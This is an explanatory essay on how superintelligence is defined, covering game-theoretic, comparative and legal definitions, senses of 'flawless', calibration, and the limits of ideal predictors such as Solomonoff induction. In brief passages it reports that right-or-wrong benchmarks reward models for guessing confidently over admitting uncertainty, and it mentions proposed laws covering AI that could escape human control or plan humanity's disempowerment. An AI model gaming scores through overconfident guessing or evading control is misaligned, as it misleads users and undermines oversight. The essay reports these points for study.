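In *Political economy of superhuman AI*, the economist Mehmet Ismail (2022) replaces words such as "far" with a scoring rule for two-player games in which both players can see every move, as in chess. The players repeat the game and swap sides, and one outperforms the other if its expected payoff is higher however many times they play. An AGI is superhuman if it meets three conditions: it outperforms a representative human in at least one game, the human never outperforms it in any game, and experts never judge its strategy to be below average for a human player. The definition therefore requires great breadth but only a small margin, since the AGI has to outperform the human in only one game.

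Ismail then proves that no such AI can exist under certain assumptions. One is that the human can read the AI's source code, and so knows its strategy, and always chooses the best reply to it. Another is that the AI cannot copy the human's brain or otherwise predict what the human will do.

The proof uses the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to stop or continue. Each time someone continues, the total payoff grows, but a player who stops at the right moment gets more than the other. Whoever moves on the last possible turn does best to stop. The other player can foresee this and does best to stop one turn earlier. The same reasoning applies to every earlier turn, so two perfectly rational players who expect rationality from each other stop at the first turn. In Ismail's version, the player who stops there gets 2 points, while a long game can bring as many as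 12. In experiments with long games of this kind, most people continue at their first opportunity and earn more by doing so.

An AI that stops at once therefore does worse than ordinary people, and experts would judge its play below average. If the AI continues, a human who has read its code can outperform it by stopping just before it does, so the AI fails the definition in both cases.

Ismail shows that the contradiction disappears if any one of the assumptions is dropped, and no actual person could read the code of a powerful AI and calculate the best reply in every game. The scoring is also questionable. An AI that continues may earn more than it would have by stopping, yet it fails because the human earned even more. By Legg and Hutter's standard, the higher payoff would count in the AI's favour. Ismail's result does show how much the outcome depends on the help people get, since an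 ideally rational person with the machine's source code can beat an otherwise unbeatable opponent.

| Definition | Humans to beat | Margin | Breadth | Time and equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | The cleverest individual | "Far" | All intellectual activities | Not specified |
| Bostrom, 1990s | The best brains | "Much smarter" | Practically every field | Not specified |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Probably the best current minds | "Greatly" | Virtually all domains of interest | Not specified |
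| Yudkowsky's scale | Every human | Significant, unless play is already optimal | All cognitive domains | Not specified |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Individuals and real-world groups | Humans cannot compete | Every practically important domain | Not specified |
| Ismail | One ideally rational player | Ahead in one game, behind in none | All two-player games with open moves | The theorem lets the human read the AI's code |
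| Genewein and colleagues | Ideal groups of tens of thousands of experts | A reliable win, about ten times faster | Virtually all human activities | Humans get ten years and 2010 technology |

### Four test cases

Four cases show how far these definitions diverge: AlphaGo, a large corporation, a fast mind, and a crowd of copies. The fast mind is a computer emulation of a typical adult's brain that runs 1,000 times faster than the original. The crowd is a million copies of an AI with median human ability, running at ordinary human speed and able to message each other.

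AlphaGo is easy to rule out, because all the definitions require breadth and it only plays Go.

A corporation can design an airliner, which no individual can, but Bostrom's definition in the 1990s excluded both companies and the scientific community. He argued that they are not intellects and that they do much worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. A corporation also fails the test set by Genewein and colleagues, because a company of human experts cannot reliably outperform the best that human experts could do together. Having many parts does not disqualify it, since their definition allows a single ASI to consist of millions of AI instances working in parallel.

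In his 2014 book, Bostrom divides superintelligence into three forms. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human intellect can do, but several orders of magnitude faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any existing cognitive system across many general domains. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter".

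The fast mind fits Bostrom's description of a speed superintelligence, but it is less clear that it meets his general definition. With two hours on its clock in a chess game, it would have 2,000 hours to think, about a working year. A typical adult who studied chess for a year would still lose to a grandmaster. Over a calendar year, the fast mind would have a thousand years to study. Nobody knows whether a typical person would master every field in that time or settle into fixed habits after the first century.

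A mind that can do 1,000 years of work in one year fails the test that Genewein and colleagues propose. It has about one year to beat 20,000 experts who work for ten years, and together those experts do 200,000 years of work.

In that single year, the million copies put in a million years of work, five times as much as the experts. But each copy has only one year, and some work has to happen in order, because a researcher needs the result of one experiment before designing the next. The copies also start with median ability, and greater numbers do not easily make up for less talent. In 1999, for example, Kasparov won a game against tens of thousands of people who voted on each move over the internet, with strong young players advising them.

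Bostrom illustrates collective superintelligence with a far larger group than a million median adults, who would only equal the population of a large city, without its most gifted residents. He imagines a planet with a million times Earth's population. If one person in ten billion is a Newton or an Einstein, 700,000 of them would be alive there at once.

The copies do have advantages that a city lacks. Genewein and colleagues point out that digital minds can copy their memories exactly and share what they learn at high speed. One copy could spend months learning pharmacology, then pass what it learned to the rest. If a median mind can reach expert level with enough study, the crowd could become a million experts in any field it needed. Running a million copies is also plausible. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, meaning computing power multiplied by gains in software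 efficiency, grows about tenfold a year. After another decade at that rate, it would be possible to run about ten billion copies of each AI instance running today, which is more than the number of people on Earth.

| Definition | AlphaGo | Large corporation | Typical mind, 1,000 times faster | Million median copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | No | No, it is not a machine | Doubtful, it may never match the cleverest people | Doubtful, for the same reason |
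| Bostrom, 2014 | No | No | Yes, as a speed superintelligence | Only if they far outdo existing organisations |
| Yudkowsky's scale | No | No | Probably not, where talent counts for more than time | Probably not |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | No | No, other companies compete with it | Probably not, a large firm can put in more hours | Only if they share skills very well |
| Genewein and colleagues | No | No | No, it cannot do enough work in a year | Probably not, though shared learning could change this |

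The verdicts would change if the mind or the copies were more capable to begin with. A million copies of the best human scientist, each running 1,000 times faster, would have a good claim to being superintelligent under every definition in the table.

### More of the same, or thoughts no human could have

The fast mind and the crowd of copies do more thinking of a familiar kind. Some critics argue that this is all anyone has described. They see the advantages usually listed for a superintelligence, such as faster processing, larger memory and instant sharing of knowledge, as better equipment for the same mental operations, much as a crane lifts things a person can't but is still only lifting. In their view, the word "superintelligence" suggests a new kind of thought for which nobody has given evidence.

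The critics also argue that an expert can explain nearly anything to a motivated learner who has enough time. They ask what would make a machine's answer intelligent rather than noise if the machine could not explain it to people even in principle.

Finding an idea is often much harder than following it. Genewein and colleagues list faster ways to multiply matrices (grids of numbers) among AI's recent achievements. A faster method is hard to discover, but a mathematician can check one with ordinary algebra. So a machine can be better than people at discovery even when people can understand what it discovers. That fits the critics' picture of how AI works today, but it also means we can't conclude that a machine is no better than people at thinking just because its results can be explained to them.

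What humans can understand "in principle" also includes things no human could understand in practice. For example, every line of a proof might be easy to check, but if the proof took ten thousand years to read, no one would ever understand the whole.

Bostrom argues for quality superintelligence partly by comparing humans with other animals. The human advantage doesn't seem to come from speed or numbers. A chimpanzee whose brain ran a thousand times faster would presumably still not learn algebra, and neither would a million chimpanzees. Some further change might put a machine as far above people as people are above other animals. Bostrom thinks a quality superintelligence could solve problems that speed and collective superintelligences could not, for practical purposes, solve directly. But he also argues that any of the three forms could eventually build the others, which would make the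 distinction less important in the long run.

The chimpanzee comparison may not neatly separate quantity from quality. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that human brains look broadly similar to chimpanzee brains, only three to four times larger. They don't claim to know whether a little more scale would produce a similar jump in AI. But if size accounts for most of the difference between the two species, more of the same hardware was enough to produce thoughts that chimpanzees cannot have. Superintelligence could then be ordinary intelligence with better equipment, as the critics say, and still produce the conceptual surprises they rule out.

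The comparative definitions judge what a system achieves, so a machine that outperforms humans through speed alone and one that does so using concepts alien to humans both qualify. Even La Forte's "supercharged general intelligence", which equals millions of top experts but is not infallible, would have a strong claim to be an ASI under the definition that Genewein and colleagues use.

### How companies use the word

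Companies that say they are building superintelligence often mean something less demanding than the published definitions. In July 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised everyone "personal superintelligence", an assistant that would know its users well and help them achieve their goals, but he set no level of performance for it. Wang, another Meta leader, uses the same word for a machine a thousand times smarter than people in every field. Giella reports that Wang finds it hard to imagine that humanity could keep control of such a machine.

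Microsoft's version of superintelligence is somewhat narrower. In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, described a "humanist superintelligence" that would tend to specialise in particular problems, with medicine as a leading example. A system that only diagnosed illness, but did so better than every doctor, could be enormously valuable. Like AlphaGo, though, it would be too narrow to meet the definitions of Good, Bostrom, and Genewein and colleagues.

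### How lawmakers use it

A legal definition has to be more precise, because people can go to prison over it. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar summarise a bill they unveiled in September 2026. The bill would outlaw AI systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" in a wide variety of tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. A separate clause covers AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which is close to the test of outwitting people. Individuals who tried to get around the ban would face up to 20 years in prison.

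The word "match" sets a very low bar. Under the bill, a system that only equalled people across a broad range of tasks would be a superintelligence, while most researchers would call it an AGI. Even one copy of the median-human AI would be illegal. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) instead describes the target as AI that *exceeds* human cognition, and adds that "superintelligence" generally refers to something beyond AGI. The summary also doesn't specify which humans a system has to match. Representative Greg Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems, but a court could have trouble deciding which ones it covered.

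An earlier bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), would have the Department of Energy run a programme to evaluate advanced AI. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, the programme must assess systems that can work autonomously for long periods, match or exceed human cognition across most domains, and potentially modify themselves to escape human control. Matching human cognition is again enough, but the autonomy and self-modification criteria narrow the description. A low threshold is also less of a problem when it leads to an evaluation rather than a prison sentence.

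The broadest official usage is in the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026. It directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The stated reason, which Giella quotes, is that today's leading systems "do much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence". A week earlier, Trump had told the United Nations that the word "artificial" makes the technology sound fake.

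The order changes the name but not what the law covers, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026). The order defines SI to include everything that already counts as AI under a federal statute, namely machine-based systems that pursue human-defined objectives and "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". This definition doesn't require a system to match humans or exceed them by any margin, so both AlphaGo and a spam filter qualify. The statute mentions prediction, as the strict definition of superintelligence does, but sets no standard for how good the predictions must be.

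Usage in government is now mixed. Giella found both terms on several federal agencies' websites, sometimes on the same page. California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu, also of California, said Congress would use "SI" only for leading language models that had met, or nearly met, "the high bar of super intelligence". The White House order may not settle the terminology, since it gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. Existing statutes will keep their current wording unless Congress amends them.

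## Different meanings of "flawless"

Under the strict definition, a superintelligence must be flawless as well as superhuman. The word "flawless" can mean at least five things when people use it about predictions, answers or decisions:

- Infallible: never wrong about anything.
- Optimal: doing as well as is possible with the information and computation available.
- Calibrated: giving probabilities that match frequencies, so that events given 70 percent happen 70 percent of the time.
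- Efficient relative to humans: having no error or missed option that humans could identify in advance.
- Highly reliable: making errors less often than some small stated rate, such as once in a million answers.

A system can meet one of these standards and fail another. La Forte demands 100 percent accuracy, which amounts to infallibility, while Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to be efficient relative to humans but not all-knowing.

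### A 70 percent chance

Suppose an urn holds 70 red balls and 30 white ones. A machine mixes them thoroughly, draws one, and puts it back before the next draw. Nobody can see inside. The best forecast is a 70 percent chance of red. Someone who makes that forecast every time will still see a white ball in about 30 percent of draws, but they haven't made a mistake, since nobody with the same information could do better.

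The usual way to grade such forecasts is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. Each forecast is a number between 0 and 1, and each outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The score is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome over many forecasts, so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

A forecast of 0.7 scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 when the ball is red and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 when it is white. Red comes up 70 percent of the time, so the expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Someone who is always certain of red scores 0 on the red draws and 1 on the white ones, which averages 0.30.

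In general, if the true chance is *p* and the forecast is *q*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The quantity *p*(1 − *p*) depends only on the event, and no forecaster can reduce it. For the urn it is 0.21. The rest of the score is the penalty for giving the wrong probability, which is zero only when *q* equals *p*. For the urn, an underconfident forecast of 50 percent and an overconfident forecast of 90 percent both score 0.25.

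The certain forecaster and the best one both favour red on every draw, so both are right 70 percent of the time. Anyone who counted only right answers would rate them equal. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) found much the same problem in tests of AI. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examined mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". On a test like that, a model that guesses whenever it is unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model that says so.

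### Optimal with what

Seventy percent is the best forecast only for someone who can't see into the urn. If a camera inside showed which ball the machine had grasped, anyone watching could predict every draw. An optimal forecaster without the camera would then do worse than an ordinary person with it. So a forecasting machine can be optimal given its information without being efficient relative to humans.

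Whether a prediction is flawless can depend on the computation available as well as the information. Suppose someone multiplies two large primes, gives a machine the product, and asks for the probability that the smaller prime ends in 3. The product contains all the information needed to answer. But if the machine can't factor it in the time allowed, it can do little better than answer 25 percent, because large primes end in 1, 3, 7 or 9 about equally often. With enough time to factor the product, the machine would have to give a better answer to count as flawless.

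Some ideals are not bound by this limit. *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, describes an imaginary device that checks the future result of every possible output and then produces the one that works best. It could break a 4,096-bit encryption key at once by checking which answer turned out to be correct. The article uses the device to explain an agent's choices without picturing a human-like mind, and warns that the device is strictly more powerful than any real superintelligence.

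The best-known mathematical ideal, universal AI or AIXI, also has unlimited computation, but it has to learn about its surroundings from experience. It starts by assigning a probability to every environment that a computer could simulate, with higher probabilities for simpler ones, and revises these as it makes observations. Genewein and colleagues state that it is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. This does not make it the best agent in each environment, and an algorithm designed for a particular set of tests may do better on them.

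AIXI is the theoretical ceiling for machine intelligence, and its method of prediction makes the fewest possible mistakes on the same kind of average. It still has to make some mistakes while it is identifying its environment.

### Calibrated without knowing much

In 1982, the statistician Philip Dawid set out a demanding standard of calibration, which Kalai and colleagues restate. On days when a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it must rain about 30% of the time, and the same must hold for every other probability they give. A weaker standard would require only that the average forecast match the overall share of rainy days.

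Perfect calibration rules out misplaced confidence, but it doesn't require much knowledge. Suppose half the days in a town have a 90 percent chance of rain and the other half have a 10 percent chance, so it rains on half of all days. A forecaster who says "50 percent" every morning without looking at the sky is perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better). A forecaster who can tell the two kinds of day apart and gives the right chance for each is also perfectly calibrated, but scores 0.09.

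Calibration can even conflict with avoiding errors. Language models begin as base models, which developers train to match the statistics of a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower limit on how often a base model will produce false statements, even if everything in its training text is true:

error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − (a small correction) − *δ*

The misclassification rate is the error rate from using the model's probabilities to sort valid statements from false ones, in a test with equal numbers of each. The correction is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, *δ*, measures miscalibration by comparing how much probability the model gives to the statements it rates as likely with how often those statements occur in the text.

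For example, each person has one correct birthday and 364 incorrect ones, and no pattern connects names with dates. If a person's birthday is not in the training text, the model can do little better than guess whether a claim about it is true. Its misclassification rate is therefore close to one half, and its error rate must be at least about 1 − *δ*. The model can avoid stating false birthdays only if *δ* is large, meaning it is badly calibrated.

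This result is narrower than it may appear. "Calibrated" here means that the model's output matches the frequencies in its training text. A system that always replies "I don't know" is badly calibrated by that measure, but it doesn't mislead anyone about its confidence. Kalai and colleagues say that hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that language models produce, are inevitable only for base models.

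### Never wrong and rarely wrong

A system that is allowed to decline questions can easily be infallible. If it always replies "I don't know", it never makes a false statement. Kalai and colleagues describe a slightly more useful system, which combines a calculator with a database of questions and answers and declines everything else. A requirement of infallibility is therefore useful only if it specifies which questions the system must answer.

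*On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI* (Bastounis, Campodonico et al., 2024) shows that the range of wordings matters too. One example is how to divide treatment time between two drugs with different dosage rates so that the patient gets a fixed total dose as quickly as possible. The question might give a rate as a fraction or describe a computer program that calculates it to any accuracy, and there are infinitely many other ways to describe the same number.

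If someone fixes one wording for each problem in the collection, there is an AI that answers every problem correctly. But an AI that accepts every wording and always gives an answer will be wrong infinitely often, however much time and memory it has. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that there can be an AI that, given a time limit, either produces a correct answer with a correct explanation or says "I don't know". With enough time, this AI solves every problem in the collection that has a single right answer.

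Turing made a related point in a 1947 lecture on an early computer. For certain logical systems, no machine can sort every formula into provable and unprovable, so a machine built to do this must sometimes fail to answer. Turing suggested letting it give occasional wrong answers instead, since mathematicians also make mistakes when they try new methods. He concluded that a machine expected to be infallible "cannot also be intelligent". This conclusion is too strong if "infallible" only means never giving a wrong answer, because a machine that sometimes gives no answer can still solve many hard problems. It is more convincing if the machine must also answer every question.

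Kalai and colleagues propose an exam rule under which a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns none, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a confidence level stated in the instructions. If *t* is 90 percent, a mistake loses 9 points, so someone who is exactly 90 percent sure can expect 0.9 − 0.1 × 9 = 0 points from answering, the same as from declining. At 99.9 percent, a mistake loses 999 points. Demanding infallibility is the limit as *t* approaches 100 percent. No number of right answers then makes up for a wrong one, so it is best to decline whenever there is any doubt, and a doctor who did so would hardly ever make a diagnosis.

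High reliability allows some errors, so it needs a specified error rate. Even a low rate can produce many errors at scale. A system that makes one error per million answers and handles a billion questions a day will make about a thousand errors daily. Genewein and colleagues require an ASI to outperform large groups of experts "reliably", but they give no rate.

Testing can show with some confidence that a system's error rate is below a given limit, but no finite run of correct answers would show that the system is infallible. If the true error rate were one in a million, the system would have about a 5 percent chance of answering three million independent questions without an error. A tester who sees three million correct answers in a row can therefore be about 95 percent confident that the rate is below one in a million.

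A tested rate also applies only to questions like those in the test. Bastounis and colleagues show how to use an AI's own program to write arithmetic questions that the AI will get wrong, if it accepts any wording and always answers. Their method could produce a trillion such questions, each at most about 3,300 characters longer than the program. Most users would never ask one, so the AI could be highly reliable in daily use and still fail every question on a list written by an opponent.

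### Efficient relative to humans

Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines an agent as efficient relative to a person, in some domain, if it never makes a real error that the person could systematically predict in advance. Errors that the person identifies only by a lucky guess or in hindsight don't count against the agent.

Arbital compares an efficient agent to the stock market. The price of a heavily traded share may be badly wrong, and next month's news may move it up or down by a third, but people can't reliably predict the direction from public information. If investors could tell that the share would be worth 10 percent more in a month, they would buy it now and push up the price until the opportunity had gone. Most people are therefore sceptical when an uncle boasts that he saw General Motors' rise coming. Arbital argues that people should be at least as sceptical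 of anyone who claims to know better than an efficient agent.

Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to a superintelligence's estimate of the number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun. If a human could work out that the estimate would be 10 percent too low, the superintelligence could work that out too and correct it. This assumes that the superintelligence can consider every hypothesis a human can. If people sometimes thought of a correct hypothesis that it couldn't consider, they could predict some of its errors.

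Efficiency in belief, which Arbital calls epistemic efficiency, concerns an agent's estimates, while efficiency in action, or instrumental efficiency, concerns its choices. An agent is efficient in action if its strategy does at least as well, by its own goals, as the best strategy a human can think of. Suppose someone predicts that a superintelligence built to make paperclips will follow a certain plan, and a listener thinks of a plan that would make more. If the machine is efficient in action, either the prediction is wrong or the listener has misjudged one of the plans. The machine won't necessarily use the listener's plan, since a third may be better than both.

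A system can be efficient in belief without being able to choose anything. A market prices companies, but nobody knows how to spend a hundred million dollars on trading and get back a nuclear reactor design that no engineer could improve. Arbital also gives examples of companies that go on making a mistake for years while investors know about it but have no way to profit from correcting it. When such a company drops the policy or fires the chief executive, its share price jumps. The price may have been a fair estimate all along of the company's value under bad management, even though the company's own choices were far from efficient.

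Whether a program counts as efficient also depends on who is looking for its flaws. A chess program from 1985 might move its queen more often than necessary, and a decent amateur could notice the habit and beat it. According to Arbital, by 2015 an ordinary player without a computer could no longer find any such flaw, and if the program made a strange move, the sensible conclusion was that the move was good. A grandmaster with hours to study the position might still conceivably have found a better one. Such cases are presumably rarer now that engines have improved.

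### Flawless or superhuman

A system can be flawless without being superhuman. Tic-tac-toe has fewer than 6,000 positions that can arise in play, and a patient person can work out a best move for each. A machine that does the same never makes a losing move, and nobody can suggest a better one. It is optimal, efficient in action and infallible about its moves, but a careful human plays just as well.

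No human has a realistic chance against the best chess engines, but the engines can still lose to each other. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* reports on a 100-game match in early 2026 between Stockfish and a newer engine, Reckless. Stockfish won 41 games, lost 23 and drew 36, for a score of 59 to 41.

A lost game doesn't by itself prove that an engine made a mistake. As the African Chess Confederation explains in its coverage of an earlier final, top engines are now so evenly matched that organisers start the games from openings that favour one side, and the engines take turns playing that side. Some openings are so lopsided that even a perfect player might lose from the worse side.

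The total score is more informative. A perfect player would get at least one point out of two from every opening, because it would make up for any loss on the bad side with a win on the good side. Over 50 pairs of games, it would score at least 50. Reckless scored 41, so it made mistakes, although hardly any human could have found them without a computer. Stockfish's 23 losses don't show whether it made mistakes too, because they might all have come from hopeless openings. Nobody has solved chess, so nobody knows how far Stockfish is from perfect play.

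The table applies the five meanings to these and earlier examples.

| System | Infallible | Optimal | Calibrated | Efficient relative to humans | Highly reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says 70 percent red, can't see into the urn | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless a person has a camera | No, if a white ball counts as an error |
| Always certain of red | No | No | No | No | No |
| Says 50 percent rain every day | No | No | Yes | No | No |
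| Always replies "I don't know" | Yes, but never useful | No | Gives no probabilities | No | Yes, but never useful |
| Perfect at tic-tac-toe | Yes | Yes | Gives no probabilities | Yes | Yes |
| Reckless at chess | No | No | Not tested here | Yes for ordinary players | Not against Stockfish |

### What a physical machine could manage

A physical machine can be calibrated, since even the forecaster who never looks at the sky is calibrated. It can also be highly reliable on questions whose answers can be found, as a pocket calculator is on arithmetic. But no machine can be highly reliable at predicting the result when the outcome is open, as with the urn.

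Although AIXI itself can't run on any computer, optimal performance within fixed limits on memory and time is possible in principle. Only a finite number of programs fit in a given computer's memory, so for any set of tasks, scoring rule and time limit, at least one program must do at least as well as every other. That doesn't guarantee that anyone could find this program or recognise it as optimal.

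Machines are already efficient relative to humans in small domains such as tic-tac-toe. A commenter on Arbital's page argues that a superintelligence would be efficient in every domain. The commenter reasons that a superintelligence is better than people at every task, including predicting its own errors, so it would already have predicted and corrected any error that people could predict in its estimates. But under Bostrom's definition, a superintelligence exceeds humans in *virtually* all domains, and spotting its own mistakes might be an exception. A machine could also be better than people at finding its errors overall and still miss a few that people would catch. The argument does make broad efficiency plausible for a machine that is very good at checking itself.

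Infallibility about everything would need a much stronger argument. The limits that Genewein and colleagues list for any ASI include the finite precision of measurements, which restricts what anyone can predict, and the halting problem, which is that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. A machine can avoid wrong answers to such questions by declining to answer, but La Forte describes a system that always picks the right answer.

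## Prediction: what the best possible predictor can and cannot do

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew all the forces of nature and the position of everything in the universe at one instant. If it could also analyse all this information, he wrote, "nothing would be uncertain" to it, and it would know the future as well as the past (quoted by AI Impacts).

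Laplace's intellect would be a flawless predictor in the sense of being infallible. It needs exact laws, exact data and unlimited calculation, and no real predictor has any of these. Laplace thought astronomy gave a feeble idea of such an intellect, and that the human mind would always remain infinitely far from it. But a predictor can lack only one of the three requirements, and what it loses depends on which one is missing.

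### Learning the laws from data

In the 1960s the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff worked out how an ideal predictor with unlimited computing power could make predictions without knowing any laws in advance. His method, Solomonoff induction, treats prediction as guessing the next digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s. A computer can store temperature readings, share prices or video as such a sequence, so the method covers these too.

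The predictor has to weigh many possible explanations of what it has seen. In an example from *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), someone passes an apartment block surrounded by police cars and an ambulance. There might have been a break-in, a murder or a drug bust, and the passer-by wouldn't think these equally likely. In Solomonoff induction, the possible explanations are all the computer programs that could have printed the observed sequence. A program *n* bits long gets a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the weight. No complete program can be the beginning of another, which keeps the total weight from exceeding 1.

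The predictor then repeats three steps:

1. Add up the weight of the programs that would print 0 next, and of those that would print 1.
2. Predict the digit with more weight behind it.
3. Look at the real digit and discard every program that failed to print it.

Suppose that a 100-bit program generates the sequence. Hutter (2011), in *Universal Learning Theory*, explains why a weighted vote of this kind makes few mistakes. Whenever the prediction is wrong, the programs that got the digit right had no more than half of the remaining weight. All the others go. The total weight was at most 1 to begin with, so it is at most 1/2 after one mistake, 1/4 after two, and 2⁻ᵐ after *m* mistakes. But the predictor never discards the program that really generates the sequence, so the total can't fall below that program's own weight:

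2⁻¹⁰⁰ ≤ remaining weight ≤ 2⁻ᵐ, so *m* ≤ 100

The sequence may go on for ever, but the predictor will get at most 100 digits wrong.

Hutter contrasts the vote with a predictor that works through a list of hypotheses, following each one until it fails. With a million hypotheses, that predictor could make 999,999 mistakes before it reached the right one. A majority vote with equal weights would make at most 19.

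The predictor can also give each digit a probability in proportion to its weight, instead of naming one digit. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026) gives the matching limit for this version. If the sequence has a description of *k* bits, the probabilities the predictor gives to wrong digits add up to at most about *k* ln 2, plus a small correction. For a 100-bit description, *k* ln 2 is about 69, and the limit covers the whole infinite sequence.

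AIXI uses this method to make predictions. Some of the method's mistakes are unavoidable. Suppose the first 100 digits come from coin tosses and every later digit is 0. A program that outputs this sequence needs only slightly more than 100 bits, most of which store the tosses. No predictor can get more than half of those tosses right on average, because the earlier tosses carry no information about the next one.

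Mistakes can also come very late. If the data come from the short program "print a million 1s, then 0s for ever", the predictor would assign a very high probability to another 1 after the first million, because "print 1s for ever" is shorter, but the next digit would be 0. There is no general way to tell whether the predictor has already made its last mistake.

When chance affects the outcome, the predictor learns the probabilities instead. With the urn of red and white balls, its forecast would settle at a 70 percent chance of red. The guarantee of finitely many mistakes applies only to sequences that a program fully determines.

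Bauwens and Kuznetsov found a further gap in the guarantees, for sequences in which only some digits follow a rule. Suppose each digit in an even position copies the one before it, as in 00 11 00 00 11, while the odd positions can hold anything. Solomonoff induction learns to copy, and the probability it gives to a wrong digit in an even position shrinks towards zero, but for some of these sequences it shrinks so slowly that the probabilities add up to infinity. No program can generate such a sequence, and any random process that a computer could simulate has zero chance of producing one. The result therefore has little practical importance, but it shows that learning a simple rule perfectly can be harder when the rule is mixed in with other material.

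### How much depends on the weights

The length of a program depends on the programming language. A program called an interpreter lets one language run everything written in another, so the lengths in the two languages differ by at most the length of the interpreter. If the interpreter is 10,000 bits long, a guarantee of at most 100 mistakes in one language becomes a guarantee of at most 10,100 in the other. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, points out that for any particular sequence, the difference between two languages can be as large as you like. Two predictors with different languages could therefore disagree for a very long time, even if both are ideal.

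The preference for short programs is often taken as a mathematical justification of Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations deserve more trust. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a paper on decisions with missing data, rejects the appeal to Occam's razor in Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, which favours simple environments in the same way. Sterkenburg is also doubtful. He thinks the method is reliable because it gives some weight to every hypothesis, and that it isn't clear what simplicity adds. The derivation above partly supports him. If the true program has weight *w*, the predictor makes at most log₂(1/*w*) mistakes, which is finite for any weight above zero. But the choice of weights affects how large this bound is, and a predictor that gave long programs more weight than short ones would learn simple sequences slowly.

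The method also assumes that the data come from a program or from a random process that a computer could simulate. Hutter considers this mild because it covers all of today's valid theories of physics. Sterkenburg quotes the statistician Schervish, who remarked that, as far as he knew, nature doesn't face the same limits on computation as statisticians do.

### Why no computer can run it

Solomonoff induction can't run on any computer, however large. Adding up the weights requires identifying which programs will print a 0 next. Some programs print all the digits seen so far and then run for ever without printing another. Because of the halting problem, no general method can distinguish these from programs that are merely slow.

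A computer can approximate the ideal by running more programs for longer and revising its forecast. But it can't calculate how close its forecast is to the ideal, and a later revision may make the forecast worse. Sterkenburg notes that anyone who wants to use the forecast must decide when to stop revising it. If a program makes that decision, the whole procedure is just another computer program, and it no longer has the guarantee that made the ideal attractive.

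Kalociński and Steifer (2025), in *Computable universal online learning*, found a similar gap in sorting items into two classes. For some collections of possible sorting rules, a learner can in theory make only finitely many mistakes, but no computer program can.

### A sequence that defeats any program

A better program can't get around the problem. For any program that predicts the next digit of a binary sequence, there is a sequence it gets wrong every time: each digit is the opposite of what the program predicts after seeing the earlier digits. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) gives this very short version of the argument. The philosopher Hilary Putnam used a similar argument in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a formal logic of induction.

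For example, suppose a program starts by predicting 0 and afterwards predicts that the last digit will repeat. We make each digit the opposite of its prediction. It predicts 0, so the first digit is 1. It then predicts 1, so the next digit is 0, and so on. The result is 101010..., which is easy to predict. A smarter program could predict this sequence, but the same procedure would produce another sequence that the smarter program would predict wrongly every time.

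A program can generate the defeating sequence by running the predictor and reversing each answer, so it needs only the predictor's code and a few extra instructions. Randomising the predictions doesn't help much, because the program can write down whichever digit the predictor is less likely to name, and the predictor will then do no better than a coin toss.

Solomonoff induction avoids this problem only because no program can carry it out. A sequence that always does the opposite of what Solomonoff induction predicts can't be generated by a program either, so the method's guarantee doesn't cover it. Sterkenburg concludes that there can be no universal prediction method, meaning one that a computer could carry out and that eventually learns every pattern a program can produce.

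Legg also shows that a powerful predictor has to be complicated. Given unlimited time and memory, a predictor slightly longer than a million bits can learn every sequence that a program of up to a million bits can generate, but a much shorter predictor cannot.

The million-bit predictor relies on a very long number, the count of programs up to a million bits long that print for ever. It runs all the programs side by side until that many have printed enough digits. It then ignores the rest, which never will, and predicts with a program that matches the data so far. This works, but there is no short master algorithm for prediction, and somebody would have to supply the count because no program can calculate it for every length.

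These results rule out a machine that can learn every computable pattern. They matter less for a machine that predicts the real world, because hurricanes and chemical reactions don't run a copy of the predictor and do the opposite. But a rival with a forecasting system's code and enough computing power could work out its next prediction and act against it.

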